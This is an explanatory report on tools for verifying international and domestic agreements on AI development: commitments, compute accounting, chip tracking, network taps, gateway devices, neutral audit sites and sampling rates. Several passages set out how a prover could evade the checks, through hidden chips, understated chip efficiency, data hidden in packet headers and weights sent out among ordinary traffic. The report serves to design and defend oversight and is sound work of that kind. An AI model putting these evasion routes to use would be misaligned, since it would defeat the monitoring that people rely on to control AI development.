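# Tools to verify AI agreements, built jointly by AI developers and governments

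## What verifying an AI agreement means, and who would build the tools

Verification lets each party to an agreement check whether the others are complying. Arms control has relied on it for decades, using inspectors to count missiles and instruments to detect nuclear tests. AI companies and governments are now discussing similar checks for AI because some of them want the option of limiting how fast, or in what way, companies develop the most capable systems. A party that accepts such a limit falls behind any rival that only pretends to accept it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as any procedure or technology that makes one party more confident of another's compliance, usually because it would expose a breach. This standard is modest and doesn't specify how much confidence a government would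 need before signing an agreement.

The companies involved are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Training builds or changes a model, while inference runs a finished model to get outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Many proposed limits apply to large training runs, but the same chips can do both kinds of work, so counting the chips in a building does not show whether they are being used for training or inference. Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers guard them and are wary of any inspector who comes near them.

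The knowledge and powers needed for verification are therefore split between developers, whose engineers know their own machines, and governments, which have legal powers and experience of inspection. One response is a joint tool, meaning verification hardware or software that developer and government staff design, inspect or operate together. Some governments already employ people who could do their share of this work. Britain has had an AI Security Institute since 2023. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

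### One cluster in May

Suppose a developer tells its government that one of its clusters, several thousand linked AI chips in a single building, did no training in May. The developer is the *prover*, the party whose compliance is in question, and the government is the *verifier*. The developer makes a *claim*, a statement precise enough for evidence to support or refute, such as "this cluster ran only inference from 1 to 31 May". A promise to develop AI responsibly is not a claim, because no log or meter reading could contradict it.

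The developer's records would settle much of the matter, but they also contain customers' requests and details of the model's design. A *commitment* gets round part of the problem. In cryptography a commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes a record without revealing it, and it has nothing to do with the "commitments" of political declarations. Each time the cluster finishes a job, the developer's software takes the record r, adds a random number n, and puts both through a hash function H, a public formula that turns any input into a short string of fixed length:

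c = H(r, n)

The developer sends c to the government at once and keeps r and n. Nobody can feasibly work back from c to the record, and the random number n stops the government from guessing likely records and hashing them until one matches. The developer also can't feasibly find a second record that gives the same c. In June the government picks some jobs at random and asks to see only those records. The developer hands over r and n for each, and the government computes the hash itself. If the developer has changed a record since May, the hash won't match c.

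A commitment shows that nobody changed the record later, but not that the record was true in the first place. The government therefore needs evidence from outside the developer's bookkeeping, for instance from a device on the network cables, or from running a job again to see whether it gives the recorded result. It also needs some assurance about every other building, because the developer could have trained a model in May on chips the government didn't know about, known as *undeclared compute*, and still be making a true claim about this cluster.

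### Who checks whom

In the May example, a company makes a pledge to its own government. Some companies already have agreements of this sort. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, under the agreements announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In the example, the company would build the tool with the government that inspects it. This is reasonable because the company's engineers know which measurements would tell training from inference on their machines, and the government's engineers know which of those measurements they would believe. Both are also subject to the same courts. A government that suspects the tool is rigged may have other ways to find out, so it need not rely on the tool alone. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheat is a well-resourced state,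 and they leave domestic rules and weaker adversaries for a separate study.

Companies could also make a pact with one another. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal, set out a scheme for frontier developers based on evaluations of their models. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that a laboratory should pause development if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In a pact, every company would be both prover and verifier, and would open its records to the competitors who could profit most from them. A government might then be useful as a third party that reads the evidence and passes on only the result, in which case a joint tool would belong to both the companies and the government. Developers seem to want something similar. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they are looking for neutral, government-backed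 guidance that could confirm a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

A treaty between states changes the parties' roles again. Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could each verify that the other was following a bilateral agreement on AI development. The American government and American developers would always be on the same side, as provers when China checks the United States and as verifiers when the United States checks China. A Chinese official would therefore see a tool they built together as one made by the other side. Its makers could have built it to report compliance whatever the chips in an American data centre were doing, or to spy on a Chinese one.

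The cooperation between a government and its AI developers that makes a tool credible at home does little to make it credible abroad. It may even make other countries more suspicious, since a government and its best engineers working closely together are the people most able to hide a flaw in the tool. Scher and Thiergart discuss this problem when they consider having a verifier rerun part of a country's declared work. The rerun would have to take place in a data centre that all parties trusted not to leak, and they call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". They also observe that many mechanisms would work for both domestic and international rules. This is true of the measurements, since a method that distinguishes training from inference in Virginia should also do so in Inner Mongolia. But a rival state would also have to trust the instrument, and would most likely come to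 do so by taking part in the design or inspection itself.

### A request from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Its one request is that the US government support international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

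The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch and 1,324 within about a week. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the first evening, which compared the signatures with LinkedIn headcounts. By that count, only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed.

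Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI's endorsement comes closest to the idea of joint tools, because the company hopes to contribute to US government-led work on mechanisms for pacing, alongside other laboratories and the open-source community. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the statement's wording.

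The statement did not ask anyone to slow down now. It names no limit, no tool and no body to do the checking, which probably helped it gather signatures. The signatories' personal comments suggest they want quite different agreements. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would begin with stronger domestic transparency while also building the capacity for verifiable international coordination. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the plan "works only if it is done internationally", as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*.

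Critics replied that the companies could just stop. "It is their company," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, in a reaction collected in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories cite competitive pressure, which Axios describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company's preferences in that game, from best to worst, are to race while the others slow down, to have everyone slow down, to have everyone race, and to slow down alone. If no company can see what the others are doing, racing is the better choice whatever they do, so everyone races. If a check exposed cheating early, each company could slow down on condition that the others did, and a cheat would gain only the head start it built up before discovery.

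The same reasoning applies to the economist Christian Catalini's question of why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. Under a verified agreement, the American laboratories would do so only while China did too. But this reasoning holds only for parties that would rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced. No tool helps with a government that prefers to race, and President Trump has made winning the race against China a national priority. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

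### A voluntary accord and a proposed compact

Amodei went further that month in an essay urging companies to slow down, and other major developers backed it, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. The administration responded with a voluntary domestic agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

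Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and an internal team is to check that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems identified in them. According to the text, it may later make sense to turn these steps into law, but the accord creates no legal duty for now. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei telling reporters that it was only "a start".

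On 3 December, after the administration's AI task force met the signatories, the White House issued a statement setting out deadlines, quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. These deadlines are voluntary, like the accord, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadline for hiring the auditors is also a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably audit against.

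The accord is very different from the check on the May cluster. Its central claim is that a company's controls are operating as intended, and each company has wide latitude to say what it intended because, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes, the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. Each company hires its own verifier, which reports to the company's board. Government staff play no part in the four layers. The accord also doesn't limit the pace of development, so even a perfect audit would not give the employees who signed in July what they asked for. The accord could still be useful by giving outside auditors some experience of working inside these companies.

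On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a more international agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI among the members of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies that Britain will chair in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: human control over AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent expert checks on how developers manage those risks, and use of AI for the public good. Burnham hopes to have the compact signed at a summit on 27–28 November 2027, but has said that waiting until then would be too slow. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

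Only the third guardrail would need tools. As drafted, it has experts checking companies but does not specify whether one state could check another. A compact on those lines could take effect as a set of domestic arrangements in which each government vouches for its own developers, and the other members would have to decide whether to believe that government.

Having developers and governments build the tools together raises three questions. The first is whether the tools can work against a prover who is trying to cheat. Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed still needed years of research, though they thought physical inspection could often substitute for missing technology. The second is how much a developer would have to show, and to whom, before a verifier could believe a given claim. The third is which arrangements secrecy and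 conflicting interests rule out even if the tools work, given that the people who understand these machines best mostly work for the companies under inspection.

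## Which claims could be checked, and what information each one requires

A government can't check whether a company has slowed down automated AI research until somebody defines what counts as slow. Any such limit needs a unit, a number and a way to measure it. In automated AI research, AI models do the work of AI researchers by proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and helping to build the next model. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, called "pacing" a vague term and proposed a narrower meaning. Under its proposal, the authorities would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to serving customers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law that includes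 "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

Loose wording can also make a promise impossible to check. The signatories of the White House accord "believe each company should implement" its four layers, so a company that believed this but hired no auditor would still have kept its promise. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee on foreign investment calls "believe" and "should" unfalsifiable and prefers "will" or "shall".

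### Five claims

Automated AI research needs chips at every stage, which makes it easier to define in concrete terms. The AI researchers are models running inference. Many of their experiments are small training jobs, and the developer benefits from a discovery when it uses it to train a large model, which can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks. A government could ask the developer to declare where its chips are, use certain clusters only for inference, keep training runs under a compute limit, let only tested models do research, and train with agreed code and data.

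Three of these requests match examples in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*: inference-only use, a model that has passed its tests, and agreed code and data. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm building a pilot checking system, wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim. The table lists what each claim would require.

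| Claim | Evidence | Who holds it | What the verifier must see | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chips are where the developer says, and there are no others | Production and sales records, inspections, satellite images, signed location signals | Chipmakers, cloud companies, the developer, intelligence agencies | Chip counts and serial numbers, plus site access or location signals | What the chips are running |
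| This cluster did inference and not training | Job records, network traffic, power readings, reruns of sampled jobs | The developer or its cloud company | Traffic and power over time, and proof that the sampled jobs match | Most prompts and outputs; the weights, if reruns happen in a sealed system |
| This training run stayed under the compute limit | Model size, amount of training data, chip-hours, efficiency | The developer and the data centre operator | Committed records, total chip-hours and a checked sum | Model design and data, if a trusted machine does the sum |
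| The model in use is the one that passed its tests | Fingerprints of the weights at testing and in use, reruns of sampled answers | The developer; the evaluator holds the tests | Matching fingerprints and the test result | Weights and most user requests; test questions can stay hidden from the developer |
| Training followed the agreed code and data | Code, fingerprints of the data, saved copies of the model during training | The developer and its data suppliers | The agreed rules, and proof that sampled stretches of training obey them | Most code and data, if an automated checker reads them |

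None of the claims would slow automated research by itself. A cluster that passed the inference-only check in May could have spent all month running automated researchers. The agreement would also have to cover which model the cluster ran, and perhaps what people used it for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers software that checks prompts, tool use and outputs for signs of prohibited research. But users could disguise their requests, and inference needs so few chips that the method would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

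Nobody can yet reliably collect most of the evidence in the table from an opponent. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges that states could not verify compliance with rules on data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. It proposes combining narrow-purpose checking hardware in data centres with a separate, mutually verified data centre for confidential calculations.

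### Finding the chips and accounting for their time

Scher and Thiergart organise their survey around three policy goals: locating AI chips, verifying that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and verifying that a model evaluation is authentic. The goals build on one another, since a verifier can't establish how chips were used if it hasn't found them.

Inspectors could start verifying where chips are immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. In a less intrusive method, each chip answers signals from servers around the world. The reply time limits how far the chip can be from each server, so it could reveal only a general location. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

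Both methods deal with declared chips. Showing that no undeclared chips exist is much harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, but it looked only for large facilities, so a fuller search would find more. Of the chips it did not trace to a company, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

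New chips are easier to follow, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors and only three make the high-bandwidth memory they need. A verifier who tracked production from now on would have to search only for the chips already in circulation. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller ones begin to look like any other building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that, as violations require less computing, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

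For known chips, it is difficult to prove that a cluster did no training. No single record can show this, although one record is enough to show that the cluster did some inference. Scher and Thiergart address this with *compute accounting*, in which the developer registers what its chips did, the verifier checks the register, and together they work out whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a violation.

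Suppose the May cluster has 5,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Over 31 days they could do about 5.4 × 10^24 operations. If the checks account for 90% of that time, about 5 × 10^23 operations could go undetected in the rest. This gap in one cluster would be harmless under a ban on training runs above 10^25 operations, but twenty clusters with the same gap could together complete a prohibited run. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, may therefore force verifiers to monitor fairly small data centres. The claim that the May cluster did no training at all is much stricter. A 10% gap would leave it unproven, because adjusting an existing model can take very little computing.

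To meet the evaluation goal, the verifier must know that the developer supplied the right model for testing, that testing exposed neither side's secrets, and that the tests were good. A fingerprint of the weights can help with the first requirement. If the tested model's fingerprint matches that of the model in use, the two models are the same, though the evaluator still needs assurance that the chips are running the model whose fingerprint they report.

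### What each side tells the other, and when

Engineers designing a checking tool need to know how a cluster behaves, but they don't need to see customers' queries or know how well the company's next model performs. Much of the sensitive material can therefore stay out of the design work, even if the finished tool later handles it.

At the design stage, developers would have to explain how the chips connect, since a device on one set of cables can't detect traffic that takes another route. They would also have to describe common faults and normal workloads, including how traffic and power use change between training, inference and idling. When a chip fails during training, the job may go back to its last saved copy and repeat some of the work, which a badly designed tool could wrongly flag as an undeclared job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025),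 a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, lists a related unsolved problem: predicting, from a workload and a cluster's specifications, how efficiently the chips should run and how much power they should draw. Without data from a real operator, such predictions would be mostly guesswork.

Governments would have to explain which threats the tool must withstand. A tool meant to catch careless record-keeping could rely on the company's own network software, but one meant to withstand a state would have to work even if the party being checked opened the casing, bribed a technician or tampered with chips before delivery. IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry that would define which properties of AI workloads its members want to verify, and by when. The consortium would also arrange shared test hardware on which engineers could tamper with prototypes and break them.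 Developers could run invented workloads on this hardware to show what normal operation looks like without handing over real jobs.

Once the tool is running, the prover supplies information about particular jobs. For the May cluster, this means the commitments, the few records the government picks for inspection, and a log of faults and maintenance. The government also needs outside readings, because self-reporting "does not replace the need for external oversight", as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts it. Recomputation, in which the verifier reruns a sampled job, would require the developer to supply the job's code, inputs and model, though these could go to a sealed machine instead of a government employee.

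The final report can be as short as "Cluster 7, 1–31 May, inference only: pass", with "fail" and "inconclusive" as the other possible results. IFP describes an AI inspector that would read sensitive files, report whether there was a breach and then have its memory wiped. Scher suggests that automated code review could produce a finding such as "this code implements a novel training algorithm" without showing the code to a human inspector. A failed check would create pressure for more detail, so the parties would need to agree beforehand on what the verifier may ask for next. Otherwise the developer might treat any follow-up question as spying, and if it refused to answer, the government might take that as an admission of a breach.

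### A compute limit, worked through

A limit on training compute is probably the easiest rule to put into numbers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict the scale of AI training. Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations in a run. For a standard language model, engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

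operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token. Only those active parameters count towards this calculation, so a model's total parameter count can overstate the computation used to train it.

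The verifier can also check this total against the data centre's computing capacity. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 100,000 chips do 4 × 10^19 a second, so the run would take 3 × 10^6 seconds, or about 35 days. If the developer declared only half the tokens, the formula would give about 17 days of work, and the developer would have to explain what the chips did for the rest of the time.

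The number of chips and the dates of a run are hard to conceal from anyone watching the site, but the numbers of parameters and tokens and the chips' real efficiency are usually secret. OpenAI published detailed information on GPT-3's design and data in 2020, as IFP notes, but companies now disclose little of this and the law mostly doesn't require them to. A developer could commit to the secret figures and let a trusted machine calculate the run's total compute, so that the verifier learned only whether it was under the limit.

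Efficiency offers the most room for undetected cheating of any of the secret inputs. The figure of 4 × 10^14 is roughly 40% of an H100's theoretical peak. If the chips really ran at 50%, they could do the declared run plus another 3 × 10^25 operations in the same 35 days. That is three times the threshold of 10^25 operations that Anthropic has proposed for deciding which developers its suggested safety rules should cover, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Hidden chips would allow slower cheating. Ten thousand of them, about the number at which satellite detection becomes unreliable, could complete the full 1.2 × 10^26 run in just under a year, or a run of 10^25 in a month.

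The formula works for *pre-training*, in which a model learns from a large body of text, but modern development has other stages that it misses:

- In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the better ones. Generating the attempts is inference, and the formula doesn't count it. Ten trillion tokens of attempts from the model above would add about 2 × 10^25 operations.
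- Synthetic data is training material written by another model. The work of writing it may take place months earlier, on a different cluster, and appear in the records as ordinary inference.
- Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. A model with 10^11 parameters and 10^13 tokens needs only 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below Anthropic's threshold, even if its teacher took twenty times as many.

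An agreement could require developers to add up all the computing that contributed to a model, including the computing used for its teacher models and synthetic data. This would close the gap in principle, but the verifier would have to trace a model's ancestry across sites, companies and years. FAR.AI's *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) listed extending compute accounting to these stages among its research questions. Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training but accept that future agreements may also need to cover later training and inference. The missing figures include how companies divide their chips among pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and customer use, which IFP would like them to publish.

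### Six sources of evidence

The compute example used several kinds of evidence because each had a gap that another could fill. Baker and colleagues apply the same idea to verifying AI agreements as a whole, with six "layers" of verification. These layers cover only large-scale activity, meaning thousands of advanced chips working for several months.

| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
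| Security features in the chip | Signed records of what the chip ran | Depends on the chip's supplier; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, for comparison with declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | An estimate of total work, which declared jobs must add up to | Probably needs separate trusted clusters to rerun and analyse jobs |
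| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of false records or secret sites | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and communications | Other parties can't easily check it |

A complete verification layer would have to establish that declared work happened as described, that the declared models, data and code have the required properties, that all time at known data centres is accounted for, and that there are no hidden data centres. A prover who wants to cheat will do so wherever the checks are least likely to detect it.

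For now, evidence from people needs the least preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that provers will be able to get round the chip features, taps and sensors until research has made substantial progress. Developers and governments working together could probably contribute most to the taps and sensors, some of which could be added to existing machines. The chip features depend on companies that design the processors, such as Nvidia, so developers and governments could not produce them on their own.

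The limit to large-scale activity also affects which claims can be checked. Baker and colleagues would expect to be able to verify a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it. A developer could add a small amount of prohibited data using so little computing that the breach would fall within the measurement error. A pledge that a model was trained on no virology data, for instance, may require more precise measurement than a pledge about most of its training.

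### What no instrument can settle

Research ideas are the hardest thing for an agreement on automated research to cover. According to an analysis Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and eight chips fit in a single server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world, and people can also come up with ideas without using any chips.

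Limits on research can still be useful. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers on a secret project would eventually want to use a large cluster, and large clusters are the most likely to be monitored. Reviewers there could check that training code contained no new method relevant to frontier AI. They would be verifying a claim about the code on a declared machine rather than a claim about what people have thought of. They would miss a new method used only in a hidden data centre.

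Improvements to training data are harder to define than new code, because no obvious line separates cleaning a dataset from making it better. Scher considers substitutes such as limiting the share of AI-generated text, or allowing no more than 5% of training data to be computer code. Inspectors could in principle measure those shares, but how to prove that a developer used the declared data needs more research. A developer could also obey a 5% limit and still choose the code so well that the model becomes a better researcher.

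Intent is difficult to verify because the same training job can make a model safer or more capable, and often does both. IFP's version of pacing would move resources from risky automated research to safety research, so someone would have to decide which category each experiment belonged to. Power readings can't show this, and project titles are easy to change. Scher suggests periodic statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no prohibited research is under way. These would require few resources, and signatories who lied would take some personal risk, but Scher considers the statements ineffective against a highly competent adversary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says pacing means that companies take "adequate time" to make their models safe, and proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company to confirm it. Those evaluators could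 form a well-informed opinion about what was adequate, but a rival might reasonably disagree on the same evidence.

The parties could avoid most disputes about intent by limiting a countable quantity, such as the share of chip-hours that a company's own research agents may use. They would then have to decide whether the limit still served its purpose. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because a perfectly verified limit on operations may fail to limit the danger. The computing needed for a given capability tends to fall, and Anthropic proposes to review its threshold every year and eventually replace it with one based on what models can do. A capability threshold would follow the risk more closely but would be much harder to verify than a count of operations, because a model that fails a test may still have the ability. Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an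 upper limit on what a model can do.

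## Recording data centre traffic and recomputing samples of it

To check that the May cluster ran only inference, a government needs a record of the cluster's activity that the developer couldn't have edited. A *network tap*, a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable, can create this record. Taps would fingerprint everything that entered or left the cluster and send only the fingerprints to the government, which would later pick some at random. For each one, the developer would have to produce the original data and let the job run again to show that the data came from declared work.

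Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes this whole process. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published it as a working draft and asked specialists to point out mistakes. The system is meant to withstand rival states with the world's best hackers, so a government checking a domestic company could probably leave out parts of it.

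### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a customer asks the developer's chatbot to summarise a contract. The request enters the cluster through a tapped cable, mixed with other customers' requests, file transfers and engineers' commands, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap can't separate individual requests, so it divides the stream into groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and computes a hash of each group.

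The hashes travel to the government along an optical fibre. A splitter, a piece of fused glass that divides a beam of light in two, gives the developer a copy of everything on that fibre. The developer hashes its own copy of the traffic and compares the results with the hashes on the fibre, which confirms that the tap is sending the government only hashes. The tap doesn't timestamp the hashes, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message. Instead, each party records when the hashes arrive.

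The developer keeps the plain traffic and writes a *manifest*, a list of which hashes cover which jobs. One hash can cover parts of more than one job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives an example in which each packet carries one token of an answer and each hash covers 150 packets. If the cluster sends a 120-token answer to one customer and then a 70-token answer to another, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. A government that picks that hash is therefore asking about both customers.

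Weeks later the government sends the hashes it picked at random over a one-way link to a sealed audit facility inside the data centre. The developer supplies the traffic behind those hashes, the manifest entries and the technical details needed to repeat the work. Each party has its own computer in the facility, and both computers hash the traffic to confirm that it is what the tap recorded. They then reassemble the contract request, run the declared model on it and compare the new answer with the recorded one. If the answers match, software checks the job against the agreement's rules, such as whether the model was on an approved list. Nothing leaves the facility until the two computers' results match. If they find no problem, the government may receive only the list of hashes they checked.

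The developer fails the check outright if it can't produce the traffic or if the traffic doesn't match the hash. If a rerun gives a different answer, the parties have to investigate, because the developer may have disguised the job or a machine may have malfunctioned. They also have to investigate if the two computers give different results.

Auditors can check a job years later if the developer has kept the records. Cankaya considers this a strength because someone disguising a job in 2026 has to guess what inspection software will be able to recognise in 2028.

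### What traffic at the edge reveals about training

Taps on the outside cables don't record training directly, because the chips mostly exchange data with one another over internal cables during training. But a secretly trained model is of little use until its weights leave the building or it starts answering requests. The taps would record the weights as outgoing traffic that no declared job could reproduce, and rerunning the declared model would produce different answers from the secret model's. The government can also use the records to check the developer's register of jobs, which helps with compute accounting.

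This only works if the developer can't send data out in a form that the hashes miss. Each packet's header contains addresses and housekeeping fields, and the sender can set some of those fields freely. Software inside the cluster could encode a message in them, or in the gaps between packets. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a "Secure Gateway Device" on the cables. It overwrites the free fields, releases packets on a fixed schedule and hashes their contents.

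Some of the replacement numbers have to be random, because an outsider who could predict them could hijack a connection. But if either party chose the random numbers alone, it could hide a message in them. The two parties choose them together instead, using commitments:

1. Each party's device picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it.
2. Once both commitments have arrived, both devices reveal their numbers.
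3. The gateway combines the two bit by bit, giving 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match.

The result is unpredictable as long as at least one party picks its number at random. Both parties can use splitters to check that the gateway inserted the agreed numbers. The design has no processor that both have to trust, which matters because rivals can't reliably rule out a hidden flaw in a complex chip.

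The gateway exists only as a design. The team's software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while one link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, so speed alone is unlikely to be the obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

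### A neutral data centre

The rerun could also take place in a "secure neutral data center" that both sides oversee, which Harack (2026) describes in *AI Verification*. The prover does its ordinary work on its own hardware, which produces commitments in a way that the verifier finds credible. It later takes its records to the neutral site, where the commitments show whether the records are genuine. Checking software then runs on the records, and only the result leaves the site.

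Harack prefers software to human inspectors because both parties can check every byte of the code to confirm that it stores and transmits nothing it shouldn't, but they can't check what an inspector remembers. The neutral site can also keep the verifier's tests secret, because a prover that knew them could prepare work that passed the tests but defeated their purpose.

Cankaya's audit facility stands on the prover's premises, and confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. In Harack's version, the developer has to entrust its records to a neutral site it doesn't control, but one such site could serve many clusters, and the verifier might find it easier to guard than a room in someone else's data centre. A company and its own government could probably agree on a site. Rival states would need the mutually trusted infrastructure that Scher and Thiergart called a tall order.

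### How many records to check

Rerunning everything would take a second data centre, but a random sample can be surprisingly small. If a fraction f of the records break the rule, a single random check misses them with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one bad record is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 0.1% of the records break the rule and the government checks 3,000 at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so 3,000 checks work as well for a cluster of 100,000 chips as for one of 5,000. If a fraction f of the records break the rule, a 95% chance of finding a violation takes about 3/f checks.

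The formula assumes that a check always exposes a bad record. If it does so only with probability d, the chance becomes 1 − (1 − df)^n. With f still at 0.1%, imperfect checks quickly become expensive:

| Chance that a check exposes a bad record (d) | Chance of catching at least one in 3,000 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 78% | 6,000 |
| 10% | 26% | 30,000 |
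| 1% | 3% | 300,000 |

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that each miss happens by chance. If the developer has found a disguise that always works, d is zero and no number of checks will expose it.

A serious breach can also take up a tiny share of the records. Suppose the May cluster's 5,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and each token takes up about 200 bytes once packaged for sending, as Cankaya and colleagues assume for a busy service. The cluster then sends out about 5.4 million gigabytes in the month. A stolen or secretly trained model of 1,000 gigabytes would make up less than 0.02% of that. If every hash covered the same amount of traffic, 3,000 checks would have a 43% chance of including part of the model, and the government would need about 16,000 checks for a 95% chance. More compact packaging would raise the chance of detection, since the model would then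 be a larger share of the traffic. The government could also use the manifest to pick more of its samples from large file transfers, though it would still need random checks in case the developer had labelled the model as something else.

### Why an honest rerun may not match

A language model produces an answer through billions of small calculations, and chips round the result of each one. The order of the steps affects the rounding. With three-digit rounding, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. In a data centre, the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling. If two possible tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that may change every later token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model given the same input 1,000 times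 produced 80 different answers, even though it was set to always choose the top-scoring token.

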